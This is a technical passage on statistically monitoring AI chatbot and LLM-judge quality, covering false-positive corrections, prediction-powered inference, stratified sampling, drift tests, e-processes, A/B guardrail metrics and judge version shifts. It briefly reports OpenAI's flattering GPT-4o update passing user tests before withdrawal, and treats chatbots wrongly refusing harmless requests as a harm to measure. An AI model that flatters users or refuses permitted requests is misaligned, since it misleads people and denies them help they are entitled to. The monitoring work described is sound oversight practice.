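The team sees the same 1,290 flags whether the detector has drifted or harm has tripled. The correction for false positives magnifies the problem by turning an 18% rise in flags into a rise of more than 200% in estimated prevalence. It subtracts the expected false positives, which are nearly all of the flags, so even a small error in that number greatly changes the remainder. If the detector improves, the estimate can even be negative.

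Such impossible results occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, applied the correction to its judge's verdicts. For the film dataset MovieLens, it estimated one of the error rates from only 3 labelled items outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that handle transactions, reports a batch in which the judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction couldn't account for these defects because its estimate can't exceed zero when nothing is flagged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when r and f are close, because it divides by a small number.

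A team has to estimate r and f from human labels, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the judge's uncorrected rate almost always missed it. But the simulated judge wrongly accepted 30% of bad answers, and most of the simulated rates were far from zero, so the results are weak evidence of how the interval would perform at a rate of 0.01%.

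Under the formula from Lee and colleagues, the chat service's team would need about 1.9 million human labels to estimate the prevalence to within half its value, even if the detector could score unlimited traffic. If people labelled random messages and ignored the detector, about 154,000 labels would be enough. With a detector that catches 90% of harm, the correction needs fewer labels than random labelling only when the false-positive rate is below roughly 0.007%. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges met the corresponding condition on human preference data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

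Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. In the chat example, the false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate. Pinterest is also suspicious of sudden rises, because label errors push a rare rate upwards. When an alarm fires, it relabels the same items, and policy experts check the positives that influence the estimate most.

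### Prediction-powered inference

A team can also correct a rate without estimating r and f separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large machine-labelled sample with a small one that both people and the machine have labelled. The small sample shows how far the machine's rate is off on average, and the team subtracts that difference from the machine's rate on the large sample:

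estimate = machine rate on the large sample − (machine rate − human rate) on the small sample

Suppose a judge looks for factual errors in 100,000 answers and flags 12%. People check another 1,000 answers from the same traffic and find errors in 100, while the judge flags 130, so the judge overcounts by three percentage points. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 12% − 3% = 9%. The human labels alone would have given 10%, but the judge flagged 13% of the small sample compared with 12% of the larger set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more errors than usual.

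The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the machine labels / N), where n and N are the sizes of the small and large samples. Suppose the judge and the people agreed on 90 errors, the judge flagged 40 answers that people accepted, and it missed 10 that people rejected. The margin is then 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, the team would have needed about 1,800 human labels to get the same precision.

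False positives and misses can cancel each other out in this calculation. The judge in the recommender audit made 24 errors, but because 8 were false positives and 16 were misses, they shifted the rate by only four points. An accurate rate therefore doesn't show that the detector is right about individual items.

For very rare failures, the basic method can make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. In the chat example, the detector and a perfect human rater disagree on about 1,010 messages per million, about ten times the number of harmful messages. The correction is therefore much noisier than the human labels, and the estimate has about ten times the variance of a human-only one.

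A refined version, PPI++, gives the machine labels an adjustable weight, λ. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) explains that λ = 0 gives the human-only estimate and that a suitable λ usually lowers the variance. For the chat detector, the best λ is about 0.08, which reduces the variance by only 7%. The detector is much more useful for choosing which messages people should label than as a second labeller.

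### Sampling where failures are likely

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of random labels needed for a given relative precision grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. A team needs about 1,500 labels to estimate a rate of 1% to within half its value, and a hundred times as many at 0.01%. Small samples usually contain no failures even when the rate is above zero. A standard rule puts the 95% upper limit on the rate after n failure-free items at about 3/n. For 2,000 items the limit is 0.15%, fifteen times the prevalence in the chat example. The ALE method amplifies a failure until it is common enough to measure, then infers the original rate. It estimates the rate for a given prompt, so it does not by itself estimate prevalence in live traffic.

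For live traffic, a team can use stratified sampling, which divides the items into groups, or strata, samples each group separately and weights each result by the group's size. Suppose the chat service can have people label 10,000 messages. A random sample of that size would contain one harmful message on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

Instead, the team has people check all 1,090 flagged messages and a random 8,910 of the 998,910 unflagged ones. They find the 90 harmful messages among the flagged ones, but usually none of the 10 that the detector missed. If they find none, there could still be up to about 336 missed messages by the 3/n rule. The team therefore knows that at least 90 messages per million are harmful and can be 95% confident that no more than about 430 are. The lower limit is much better than a random sample could provide, but the upper limit is no better,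 because the flags don't help people find harm that the detector misses.

This design also prevents the false alarm in the earlier example. If the false-positive rate rises to 0.12%, people have 200 more flagged messages to check, but they mark those as harmless and still find 90 harmful ones. The team spends more time labelling, but the estimate stays the same.

Pinterest uses a more gradual version, in which an item's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its views and with a risk score from another model. The estimator divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, so an item with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, this sampling method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 at the same labelling budget.

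In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When they made the risk score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that when people decide the labels, a poor sampling classifier can waste their effort but can't bias the result.

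Once a team has stratified by score, more elaborate corrections may add little. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on four existing datasets with human labels. With items divided into ten score bins, the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00 to 5.27% in the main tests. The paper suggests starting with proportional sampling within score bins and a weighted average of the human labels.

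Unequal sampling sometimes helped more, but it could also increase the error when confident scores led to too few labels in groups where people's verdicts varied. The percentages may not hold for rare harm, because the datasets covered preferences and whether cited evidence supported an answer. The risk from confident scores does apply to the chat service, whose unflagged messages look safe because the detector gave them low scores.

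### Common change detectors

A team also needs to notice when the rate changes. Two common methods, the population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compare a quantity's distribution between two periods. CUSUM and Page–Hinkley track a single number over time.

To calculate the population stability index (PSI), a team sorts items into bins, such as topics or ranges of message length. For each bin, the team calculates (a − b) × ln(a/b), where a is the bin's share of items in the current period and b is its share in the reference period. The PSI is the sum of these values. By a common convention, a total below 0.1 means little change and a total above 0.25 means a large change, but these cut-offs have no specified false-alarm rate.

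In the earlier example of traffic drift, sensitive conversations doubled from 1% to 2% of traffic, and harmful answers doubled too. The PSI for sensitive versus all other conversations is 0.007, so the team would see no cause for concern. If homework questions rise from 10% to 30% of traffic when the school year starts, the PSI is 0.27, although the answers may be no worse than before.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a numerical quantity, such as the detector's score, across two periods without sorting it into bins. For every possible value, it calculates the share of items at or below that value in each period. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With n items in each period, a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) is significant at the 5% level. For 100,000 answers per period, the threshold is 0.61 percentage points, but a rise in harmful answers from 40 to 80 per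 100,000 can change these shares by at most 0.04 points. The team would need about 23 million answers per period to detect that rise, and a sample that large would also make tiny, harmless shifts significant.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, detects small changes that persist. Each week the team takes the metric, subtracts its normal value and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the normal rate is 40 per 100,000, the allowance is 5 and the threshold is 30. If the weekly figures are 52, 49, 55, 51 and 54, the total rises to 7, 11, 21, 27 and then 36, so the alarm goes off in the fifth week even though no figure crossed the weekly limit of 60.

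Page–Hinkley also accumulates deviations, but it measures them from the average of all the data so far, so the team doesn't have to specify a normal value. It raises an alarm when the cumulative sum has risen far enough above its lowest point. If the same five figures follow ten weeks at exactly 40, the rise is only 23, because the average has moved up too. A slow deterioration can therefore raise the baseline, which makes the measured deviations smaller.

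PSI and Kolmogorov–Smirnov usually monitor inputs or scores, which can shift without the product getting worse. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) instead tests whether a chosen measure of error has worsened, and so ignores harmless shifts, but measuring error requires labels. CUSUM and Page–Hinkley can track such a measure, but if it comes from a detector, an alarm may still mean that the detector has changed. At Pinterest, day-to-day movement in many policy areas comes less from sampling error than from shifts in topic and in how the labeller interprets the policy, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

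### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A 5% significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If the team instead tests each day's new data and the true failure rate stays the same, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after 14 days and 79% after 30. Over a year, a false alarm is virtually certain.

Some teams repeat the test each day on all the data since launch. Consecutive tests share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than they would if each test used only new data. With equal batches of data and a 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely. A team that acts on the first significant result may therefore be reacting to a chance fluctuation. In Li's experiment on one dataset,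 a 5% test repeated on a rolling window raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

The team could divide the 5% among all the planned tests. For daily tests over a year, that leaves 0.014% each. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, but it ignores the overlap between the tests, so it makes real changes unnecessarily hard to detect. It also requires the team to decide in advance when monitoring will end.

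### A test built from bets

An anytime-valid test avoids these problems by treating evidence as winnings in a betting game. Suppose a product must not refuse more than 2% of harmless requests. People check randomly chosen harmless requests one at a time, and an imaginary gambler bets that the true rate is above 2%.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After each request, the team multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(x − 0.02), where x is 1 if the product refused the request and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet (unrelated to the weight λ in PPI++). With λ = 1.5, each refusal multiplies the wealth by 2.47 and each answered request multiplies it by 0.97. If the refusal rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.47 + 0.98 × 0.97 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. If the wealth grows large, that is therefore evidence that the rate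 is above the 2% limit.

Jean Ville's 1939 inequality shows how strong the evidence is. If the rate is within the limit, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, as *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) summarises it. For α = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. When the rate is within the limit, the game isn't favourable, so the average final wealth can't exceed the starting wealth of 1. If the gambler reached 20 in 6% of games, those games alone would contribute 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 to the average, and the other games couldn't offset this because wealth is never negative. The probability of reaching 20 therefore can't be above 5%.

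The word "ever" makes the test anytime-valid, meaning the team can look after every request and stop whenever it likes without raising the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call such a running record of evidence an e-process. An e-process is never negative, and if the product is within its limit, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 no matter when the team stops. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville's inequality is central to turning e-processes into sequential tests.

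If the product refuses 10 of the first 200 requests, or 5%, the wealth reaches about 26, which is enough to raise the alarm. If it refuses 4 of 200, or 2%, the wealth falls to about 0.1. The size of the bet affects how quickly the test detects a real problem, but not the false-alarm guarantee. With λ = 10, for example, each answered request reduces the wealth by a fifth, so the wealth usually shrinks to almost nothing even if the product refuses 5% of requests. Software can adjust λ from past results, as long as it sets each bet before its result is known.

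A long healthy period makes the test slower to detect a later rise in the refusal rate. After 1,000 requests at a 2% refusal rate, the wealth with λ = 1.5 is typically below 0.00001. If the rate then jumps to 5%, the wealth takes about 900 requests to reach 20, instead of about 180 from a fresh start. Bets that shrink when there is no evidence reduce these losses. The team can also restart the test, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. If the team restarts weekly with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, so the team would have to divide its false-alarm allowance among the restarts.

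Monitoring several metrics also requires a higher alarm threshold for each one. Li's monitor follows five quality scores in each of six topics, which makes 30 e-processes. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%, it raises the threshold for each from 10 to 300. Separating the topics can still be worthwhile. In Li's test with a mild decline confined to one topic, monitoring all topics together never detected the decline.

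### Labels that are right and stay right

An anytime-valid test controls false alarms caused by chance but does not correct a bad measurement. All the methods above depend on labels that the team treats as correct. Lee and colleagues, for instance, assume that human raters agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure.

Even very good raters can distort the estimate of a rare failure rate. If 100 messages per million are harmful and raters wrongly label one in 10,000 harmless messages as harmful, they add about 100 false cases per million and double the estimate. In the stratified example, each checked unflagged message counts as 112 messages, so one mistaken label adds 112 harmful messages to the weekly figure. Someone should therefore recheck every positive label in that group. Raters also need to work independently of the detector. In the recommender audit, the labelling form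 displayed the judge's verdict, which could pull people's labels towards it, according to the paper.

When the failure rate changes, old labels can bias prediction-powered inference but not the Rogan–Gladen formula. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of good answers, and the team measures its errors when a quarter of answers are failures. The judge then flags 45% of answers, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 20 points. If the true failure rate later rises to 50%, the judge flags 60%, and subtracting the old 20 points gives 40%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 50%, because the judge's two error rates haven't changed. If the judge changes, the old error rates are wrong, but prediction-powered inference with fresh human labels still works.

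Error rates can also change without any change in the detector. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages on sensitive topics and 0.05% of the rest. If sensitive topics make up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.1%. If their share rises to 1.4%, the overall rate rises to about 0.12%, and the corrected prevalence triples, as in the central example. A check on old messages would show no drift in the detector. Pinterest guards against this by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, so its error estimates match current traffic.

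Fixed human labels have the opposite weakness. They make changes in the judge visible, but they reflect the standards in use when people wrote them. Li points out that if those standards change, a growing gap between the judge and the old labels may mean that the labels are out of date rather than that the judge has become less accurate. Li recommends periodically relabeling the items by the current standard.

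## Guardrail metrics in randomised tests on users

An A/B test measures both groups of users in the same period with the same detector, so neither traffic drift nor instrument drift can explain a difference between them. The detector's false positives also largely cancel out when the team subtracts one group's measured rate from the other's. With r again for the share of failures that the detector catches and f for its false-positive rate:

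measured difference = (r − f) × true difference

The detector's errors still make the test less sensitive. If r is 60% and f is close to zero, a true rise of 0.15 percentage points shows up as 0.09 points and would pass under a limit of 0.1. The errors also stop cancelling if the new version changes them, for example by wording refusals in a way the detector doesn't recognise.

### Why "no significant harm" is weak evidence

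Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses a harmless request from 1% of its users, and the team wants to release a faster version. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data show a rise in the refusal rate. If they don't, the team may conclude that the new version is harmless, but small tests often miss real increases. With 10,000 users in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level misses a true rise from 1% to 1.2% about 60% of the time, and with fewer users it misses the rise more often.

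Dmitriev and colleagues include this mistake among their twelve pitfalls. In one test on the MSN home page, page views per user rose by a statistically insignificant 0.5%. A change of that size matters for MSN, but the confidence interval ran from about −5% to +5%, and the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. The test therefore couldn't show that page views had stayed the same.

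A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin, here 0.1 percentage points, and assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much. It releases the version only if the data rule this out. In practice, the team takes the measured rise in refusals, adds 1.645 standard errors and checks that the total is below 0.1 points. The number of users needed in each arm is:

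n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / margin²

With p = 0.01 and a margin of 0.001, n is about 122,000. The 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided 5% level, so a version that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 corresponds to a power of 80%, which is the chance that an equally good version passes. If the current version refuses 1,220 of its 122,000 users, the new one can refuse up to about 1,260 and still pass.

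A small test no longer makes it easier for a bad release to pass. With 10,000 users per arm, the new version would have to measure more than 0.1 points better than the old one. But halving the margin to 0.05 points raises the number of users needed to about 490,000 per arm. Somebody also has to choose the margin, because it can't be derived from statistics alone. In a product with ten million weekly users, a margin of 0.1 points allows 10,000 more people to have a harmless request refused each week, and the choice depends on whether the new version's extra speed is worth that.

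The calculation counts each user once. If the team counts requests instead, it has to allow for one person's requests being similar, because someone who asks about the same medicine every day may get the same refusal every day. For ratios, Dmitriev and colleagues prefer to calculate each user's rate and then average the rates. Heavy users then count no more than anyone else, and the variance is easier to calculate.

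### Spotify's rule for several metrics

Most tests have more than one guardrail metric, so the team needs a rule for turning many results into one decision. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* describes Spotify's rule, which gives metrics four roles, each with a condition that a release has to meet.

| Role | Example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one success metric is significantly better |
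| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test |
| Deterioration | Share of users whose app crashes | No success, guardrail or deterioration metric is significantly worse |
| Quality | Number of users in each arm | No test finds a fault in the experiment itself |

People who test many metrics usually tighten the significance level, because each extra metric makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. Success metrics need this correction because an improvement in any one of them is enough. With five success metrics, Spotify would test each at 1% instead of 5%. Guardrail metrics don't need it, because a change must pass every guardrail to be released. A change that harms podcast listening by the full margin passes the podcast test at most 5% of the time, and adding other guardrails can only make it harder to release.

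Each added guardrail makes a good release more likely to fail. If ten independent guardrail metrics each have an 80% chance of passing a harmless release, the chance that all ten pass it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Spotify therefore raises the power of each test to 1 − β/(G + 1), where G is the number of guardrail metrics and β is the highest acceptable probability that the whole decision misses a good release. With β = 20% and five guardrail metrics, each test needs a power of 96.7%. In the refusal example, this increases the sample from 122,000 to about 240,000 users per arm.

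The paper tests this in a simulation with five success metrics, five guardrail metrics and four further checks. When the metrics were independent and the new version improved the success metrics but left the guardrail metrics unchanged, the rule approved it 25.5% of the time without corrections and 85.9% of the time with them. Tightening only the significance level gave an approval rate of 32.3%. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the rule approved 61.8% of good releases even without corrections, so the benefit of the corrections depends on how correlated the metrics are.

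Spotify also tests each guardrail metric for deterioration, because a release can pass the non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse. Suppose a test with a million users per arm measures a rise in refusals of 0.05 points, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.073. The whole interval is below the 0.1 margin, so the release passes the non-inferiority test, but it is also above zero, so Spotify's rule would block the release. This can't happen at the planned size of 122,000, because a measured rise must be below about 0.03 points to pass and above about 0.07 to be significant. The paper recommends the extra test as protection against overly generous margins, which experimenters choose themselves. In very large tests, the margin then hardly matters, because almost any real loss will block the release.

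For metrics tested just for deterioration, the rule requires only "no significant harm". The paper acknowledges that this is not evidence of safety, but accepts it so that non-specialists don't have to choose a margin. It also warns that experimenters leave metrics out of the guardrail set when the required sample is too large, then look at them anyway when they decide. Leaving them out doesn't reduce the number of users needed, and the team no longer knows its risk of a wrong decision.

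In the two parts of Spotify that run most of its tests, about 12% of experiments find an improvement, according to the company's *Beyond Winning*. About 64% produce a usable result, meaning an improvement, a regression or, if the test had enough power for every metric, a reliable finding of no effect. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, attributes these rollbacks to regressions that guardrail metrics detected. But the article also counts features that failed to improve their target, so the 42% doesn't measure how often guardrail metrics detect harm. Spotify sells the testing platform that the article promotes.

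### Airbnb's three guardrails

Airbnb's rule needs fewer users but is less strict. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three checks, and an experiment that fails any of them goes to the affected teams for review.

- The impact guardrail fails if a metric gets worse by more than a threshold, t.
- The power guardrail requires the standard error to be below a set fraction of t, such as 0.8t, so that the team runs the test for long enough.
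- The "statistically significant negative" guardrail escalates any significant decline, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

The impact guardrail uses the measured difference without allowing for its uncertainty. In the refusal example, with t at 0.1 points, the power guardrail requires about 31,000 users per arm, a quarter of what the non-inferiority test needs. But a version that is worse by exactly 0.1 points has a 50% chance of passing the impact guardrail, compared with 5% under the non-inferiority test. About 11% of harmless versions would fail the impact guardrail. The third guardrail adds nothing in a test of this size, because any rise large enough to be significant would already have failed the impact guardrail. It becomes useful in larger tests, like Spotify's deterioration tests.

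Airbnb can raise t for experiments that cover a smaller share of users, so that they don't take much longer than the rest. The smaller share limits harm during the test, but if Airbnb then releases the change, all users get the larger decline that the higher t allowed.

The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stopped about five of them. A flag therefore leads to a discussion, after which the change usually goes ahead. The figures don't show whether the reviewers were right, or how many harmful changes went unflagged.

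Airbnb has a separate system for severe problems, which gives near real-time results for the first 24 hours of an experiment. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, consider 24 hours long enough to catch major issues before the fuller results arrive. Checking this often requires a statistical test that allows for repeated looks at the data.

### When the experiment itself is faulty

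All these rules assume that the two arms are comparable. The basic check is to count the users in each. If the split differs from the plan by more than chance can explain, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch.

Suppose the team planned an even split of 244,000 users but finds 123,000 in one arm and 121,000 in the other, or 50.4% and 49.6%. To test whether chance could explain this small difference, the team squares each arm's deviation from the expected 122,000, divides by 122,000 and adds the two results, which gives 16.4. Chance would produce a value that large about once in 20,000 experiments. The same percentages would be unremarkable with 1,230 and 1,210 users.

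Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's tests had a mismatch between the planned and actual split of users. Microsoft withholds the results of any experiment whose split would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 tests, because missing users are rarely a random selection. When MSN increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, engagement appeared to fall because some people used the new carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. After engineers fixed the filter, the result was a clear increase. A chatbot company that excludes suspected bots could drop its heaviest users from the data in the same way.

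Another common cause is restricting the analysis to users who saw the new feature. If a team tests a new safety filter and analyses only the users it blocked, the other arm has no matching group because the filter didn't run there. The team can fix this by running the filter silently in the other arm and recording whom it would have blocked.

A guardrail metric for a rare event can be badly wrong without a detectable mismatch in the number of users in each arm. With 244,000 users, Microsoft's threshold corresponds to a gap of about 1,700 users between the arms, but only about 1,220 users in each arm get a refusal. If a bug in the new version deleted the records of every user it refused, the measured refusal rate in that arm would fall to zero, and the mismatch test would usually not detect the missing users.

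Dmitriev and colleagues describe a similar fault at Skype. A test of a new way to deliver notifications to iPhones unexpectedly changed several call metrics. The new method kept the app awake for a few extra seconds, which gave it time to send more of its stored logs, so the two arms lost different amounts of data. They recommend comparing the events the app reports with the server's own records. A chatbot's server has a record of the refusals it sent, so the team can check how many of them reached the metric.

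The denominator of a ratio can also differ between the arms. In another MSN test, opening links in a new tab raised the home page's average loading time by 8.32%. The average rose, although no page had become slower, because users stopped returning to the home page with the back button, and those quick reloads had been lowering the average.

The same could happen to a chatbot's refusal rate. Suppose the chatbot refuses 80 of 4,000 opening questions and 20 of 6,000 follow-ups. Its overall rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. A new version gives fuller answers, so users send only 3,000 follow-ups, and it refuses 10 of them. The overall rate is now 90 out of 7,000, or 1.29%, although the chatbot refuses each kind of request at the same rate as before. A team can see this by tracking the two kinds separately.

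### Tests of language-model products

Much of the advice on A/B tests of language-model products comes from companies that run or sell such tests. GrowthBook's *Why traditional A/B testing breaks down for AI products*, from a seller of testing software, overstates the problem when it argues that the standard method fails partly because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. This random variation makes each user's result less predictable, but it doesn't favour either arm, and the sample-size formula for refusals already allows for it.

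GrowthBook's point about the number of variants is more serious, because someone can rewrite a prompt in half a minute and a team may therefore test dozens of versions. Spotify's argument against tightening the significance level applies to one release with several guardrail metrics, not to many candidate releases. If twenty prompts each raise refusals by the full margin and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The team should therefore test the chosen prompt again on new users.

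For features built on its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft tracks the share of prompts that the content filter blocks and the share of responses that it cuts off. These guardrail metrics are easier to interpret in a randomised test because the users in both arms start out alike. If both arms use the same filter, a rise in blocked prompts means the new version has changed what people send. For instance, they may be rewording and resending requests that it handled badly. If the experiment changes the filter itself, the metric mainly measures how strict the new filter is.

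Each feature needs its own latency limit. Microsoft, which runs A/B tests of different models in its programming tools, notes that precision matters more than speed when a model reviews a proposed code change. Changes that users don't see directly, such as a move to cheaper servers, also need guardrail metrics. Microsoft advises using product-wide metrics for these changes, and cautions that even mature metric definitions can contain bugs.

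### Small losses that add up

Each release gets a new margin, so small losses can add up. If twenty releases each lose 0.5% of a metric, the total loss is about 9.5% (1 − 0.995²⁰). Statisticians who work on drug trials call a similar problem biocreep. In the refusal example, a version that adds 0.05 percentage points to the refusal rate has about a one-in-three chance of passing the non-inferiority test with 122,000 users per arm. If twenty such versions eventually pass, the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, although each increase was within the margin.

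Improvements in other metrics may justify some of these losses, but the improvements aren't always real. GrowthBook calculates that if only 10% of tested changes work, about 22% of the statistically significant successes are false positives. In those cases, the team accepts a loss without getting the improvement it expected.

One remedy is a long-term holdback group, a random set of users who stay on the old version while everyone else receives the new releases. The accumulated loss is much easier to detect than the loss from each release. A holdback group of 2,000 users would almost certainly reveal a rise from 1% to 2%, and about 15,000 would detect a total rise of 0.2 points with 80% power. But the company has to keep the old model, system prompt and filters running, and the held-back users miss the improvements. The company also can't reasonably withhold a fix for a dangerous fault, so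 the group will need some safety updates, and the comparison can't measure the effects of those updates. If dissatisfied users leave one group faster than the other, the groups also become less comparable.

A team can instead test every release against the same old version, such as January's. If two releases have each added 0.05 points to the refusal rate, a third that adds the same amount would be 0.15 points worse than January's version, and would almost certainly fail a test with a 0.1-point margin. The team needs to run the old version only during tests, but it can't use the refusal rate recorded in January instead, because changes in traffic would distort the comparison.

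The third remedy is a cumulative budget, for example a total rise of no more than 0.2 points a year. Each release uses part of it, and when it runs out, the next release must not add any refusals. The central board proposed in *Neutral Is Not Free* could manage this budget.

Losses measured in release tests are a poor basis for a running total, because versions often pass partly by luck. Among versions that truly add 0.05 points to the refusal rate and pass the test with 122,000 users per arm, the average measured rise is only about 0.006 points, so the team would record almost no loss while the refusal rate climbed. For each release, the team should instead add a fresh measurement taken after the decision, and check the total against a holdback group.

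### Harms that the tests miss

Suppose 1% of users write in Finnish, and a new version raises the refusal rate for them from 1% to 5%. The overall rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points, and the release has about a 40% chance of passing. Counting refusals separately for these users would easily reveal the problem, since the count would rise from about 12 to 61 per arm. Rydberg therefore recommends guardrail metrics for individual segments, but this only helps with segments that someone has thought to track.

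Slow harms may not appear until after the test. Dmitriev and colleagues describe the opposite case, a benefit that faded. When Microsoft's Edge browser showed some users a one-time suggestion to add a favourite site, clicks on favourite sites rose by 2.07% over the four-week test, but the effect didn't last beyond the first visit. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could take months to develop, and in a two-week test its early signs might look like higher engagement. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well with users in A/B tests before the company withdrew it. Splitting the results by day can show whether an effect is growing, and keeping a holdback group of users on the old version after launch extends the comparison, but both methods depend on a metric that captures the harm.

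Rare harms require impractically large tests. With a margin of a tenth of the current rate, a test for a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users needs about 12 million users per arm. If a harm affects one user in a million, an arm of 122,000 users has only about an 11% chance of including even one case. Teams have to look for such failures with offline evaluation or targeted sampling.

Adding users to a test won't reveal a harm that the product never records. Someone who follows bad medical advice may become ill weeks later and never mention it to the chatbot. If the chatbot helps a user write a convincing scam message, the victim may not be a user. The team would find no difference between the arms, even if the new version had doubled the number of victims.

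## Controlled tests of judges that drift

Researchers use "judge drift" for two different failures. Li uses it for instrument drift, in which a new model or prompt changes how the judge scores the same answers. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it for an unchanged judge that agrees with people's ratings less often than it did. This happens when the answers it has to score change. "Loss of agreement" is a clearer name for the second failure, because the judge still scores any particular answer as it did before.

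The two failures need different repairs. If a supplier has updated the judge, the team can return to the old version, as long as the supplier still offers it. If the answers have changed, this does not help, because the old version is the one that is failing.

### What an update does to a judge

Some teams plan on a newer judge being stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* with three open-weight models, whose exact versions anyone can download and keep. The old and new versions scored the same 348 machine-learning research proposals, whose defects human reviewers had already identified.

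Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.3 on a small test set of proposals chosen to be sound or flawed. On a broader sample, it was stricter by only 0.11, which could be due to chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

The Mistral judge gave nearly all the proposals the same score, so no threshold could separate the good ones from the bad. Its average score had also risen, and a team that compared only averages could easily mistake the problem for leniency and raise the threshold. The judge still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores. On code reviews, the same version could still tell good work from bad.

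Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all scores move by about the same amount, the team can convert old scores to the new scale. If the ranking of items changes, no conversion can restore the order, so the team has to re-score the old items with the new judge. If the scores bunch together, the team shouldn't use the new judge for that task. About 200 judge calls on a prepared test set should show which change has happened. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs for this check after seeing some of their data. They have since tried it on only two pairs of commercial models, where it gave the matching diagnosis.

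Other studies also find that model updates do not shift judges in a consistent direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that mark essays. All five changed how severe the marks were, and four measurably changed agreement with human markers. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), successive releases of the MiniMax model differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, which could be chance. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied judges that rate search results and found that an update's effect can depend on the judging prompt. Teams therefore have to test each update with their own prompts and the kinds of answers they evaluate.

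### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

Li built a monitor for this purpose and tested it by deliberately changing the judge. The monitor uses a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to score every answer and a strong one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score a random 30%. It combines their scores using prediction-powered inference. A set of e-processes raises the main alarm if quality on any topic falls clearly below its normal level, but a stricter judge can also set off this alarm.

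Li therefore adds an anchor set of 200 answers with fixed human labels. After every fifth live answer, the current strong judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. This runs the earlier check on stored answers continuously. If the anchor scores shift by more than chance can explain, the judge must have changed.

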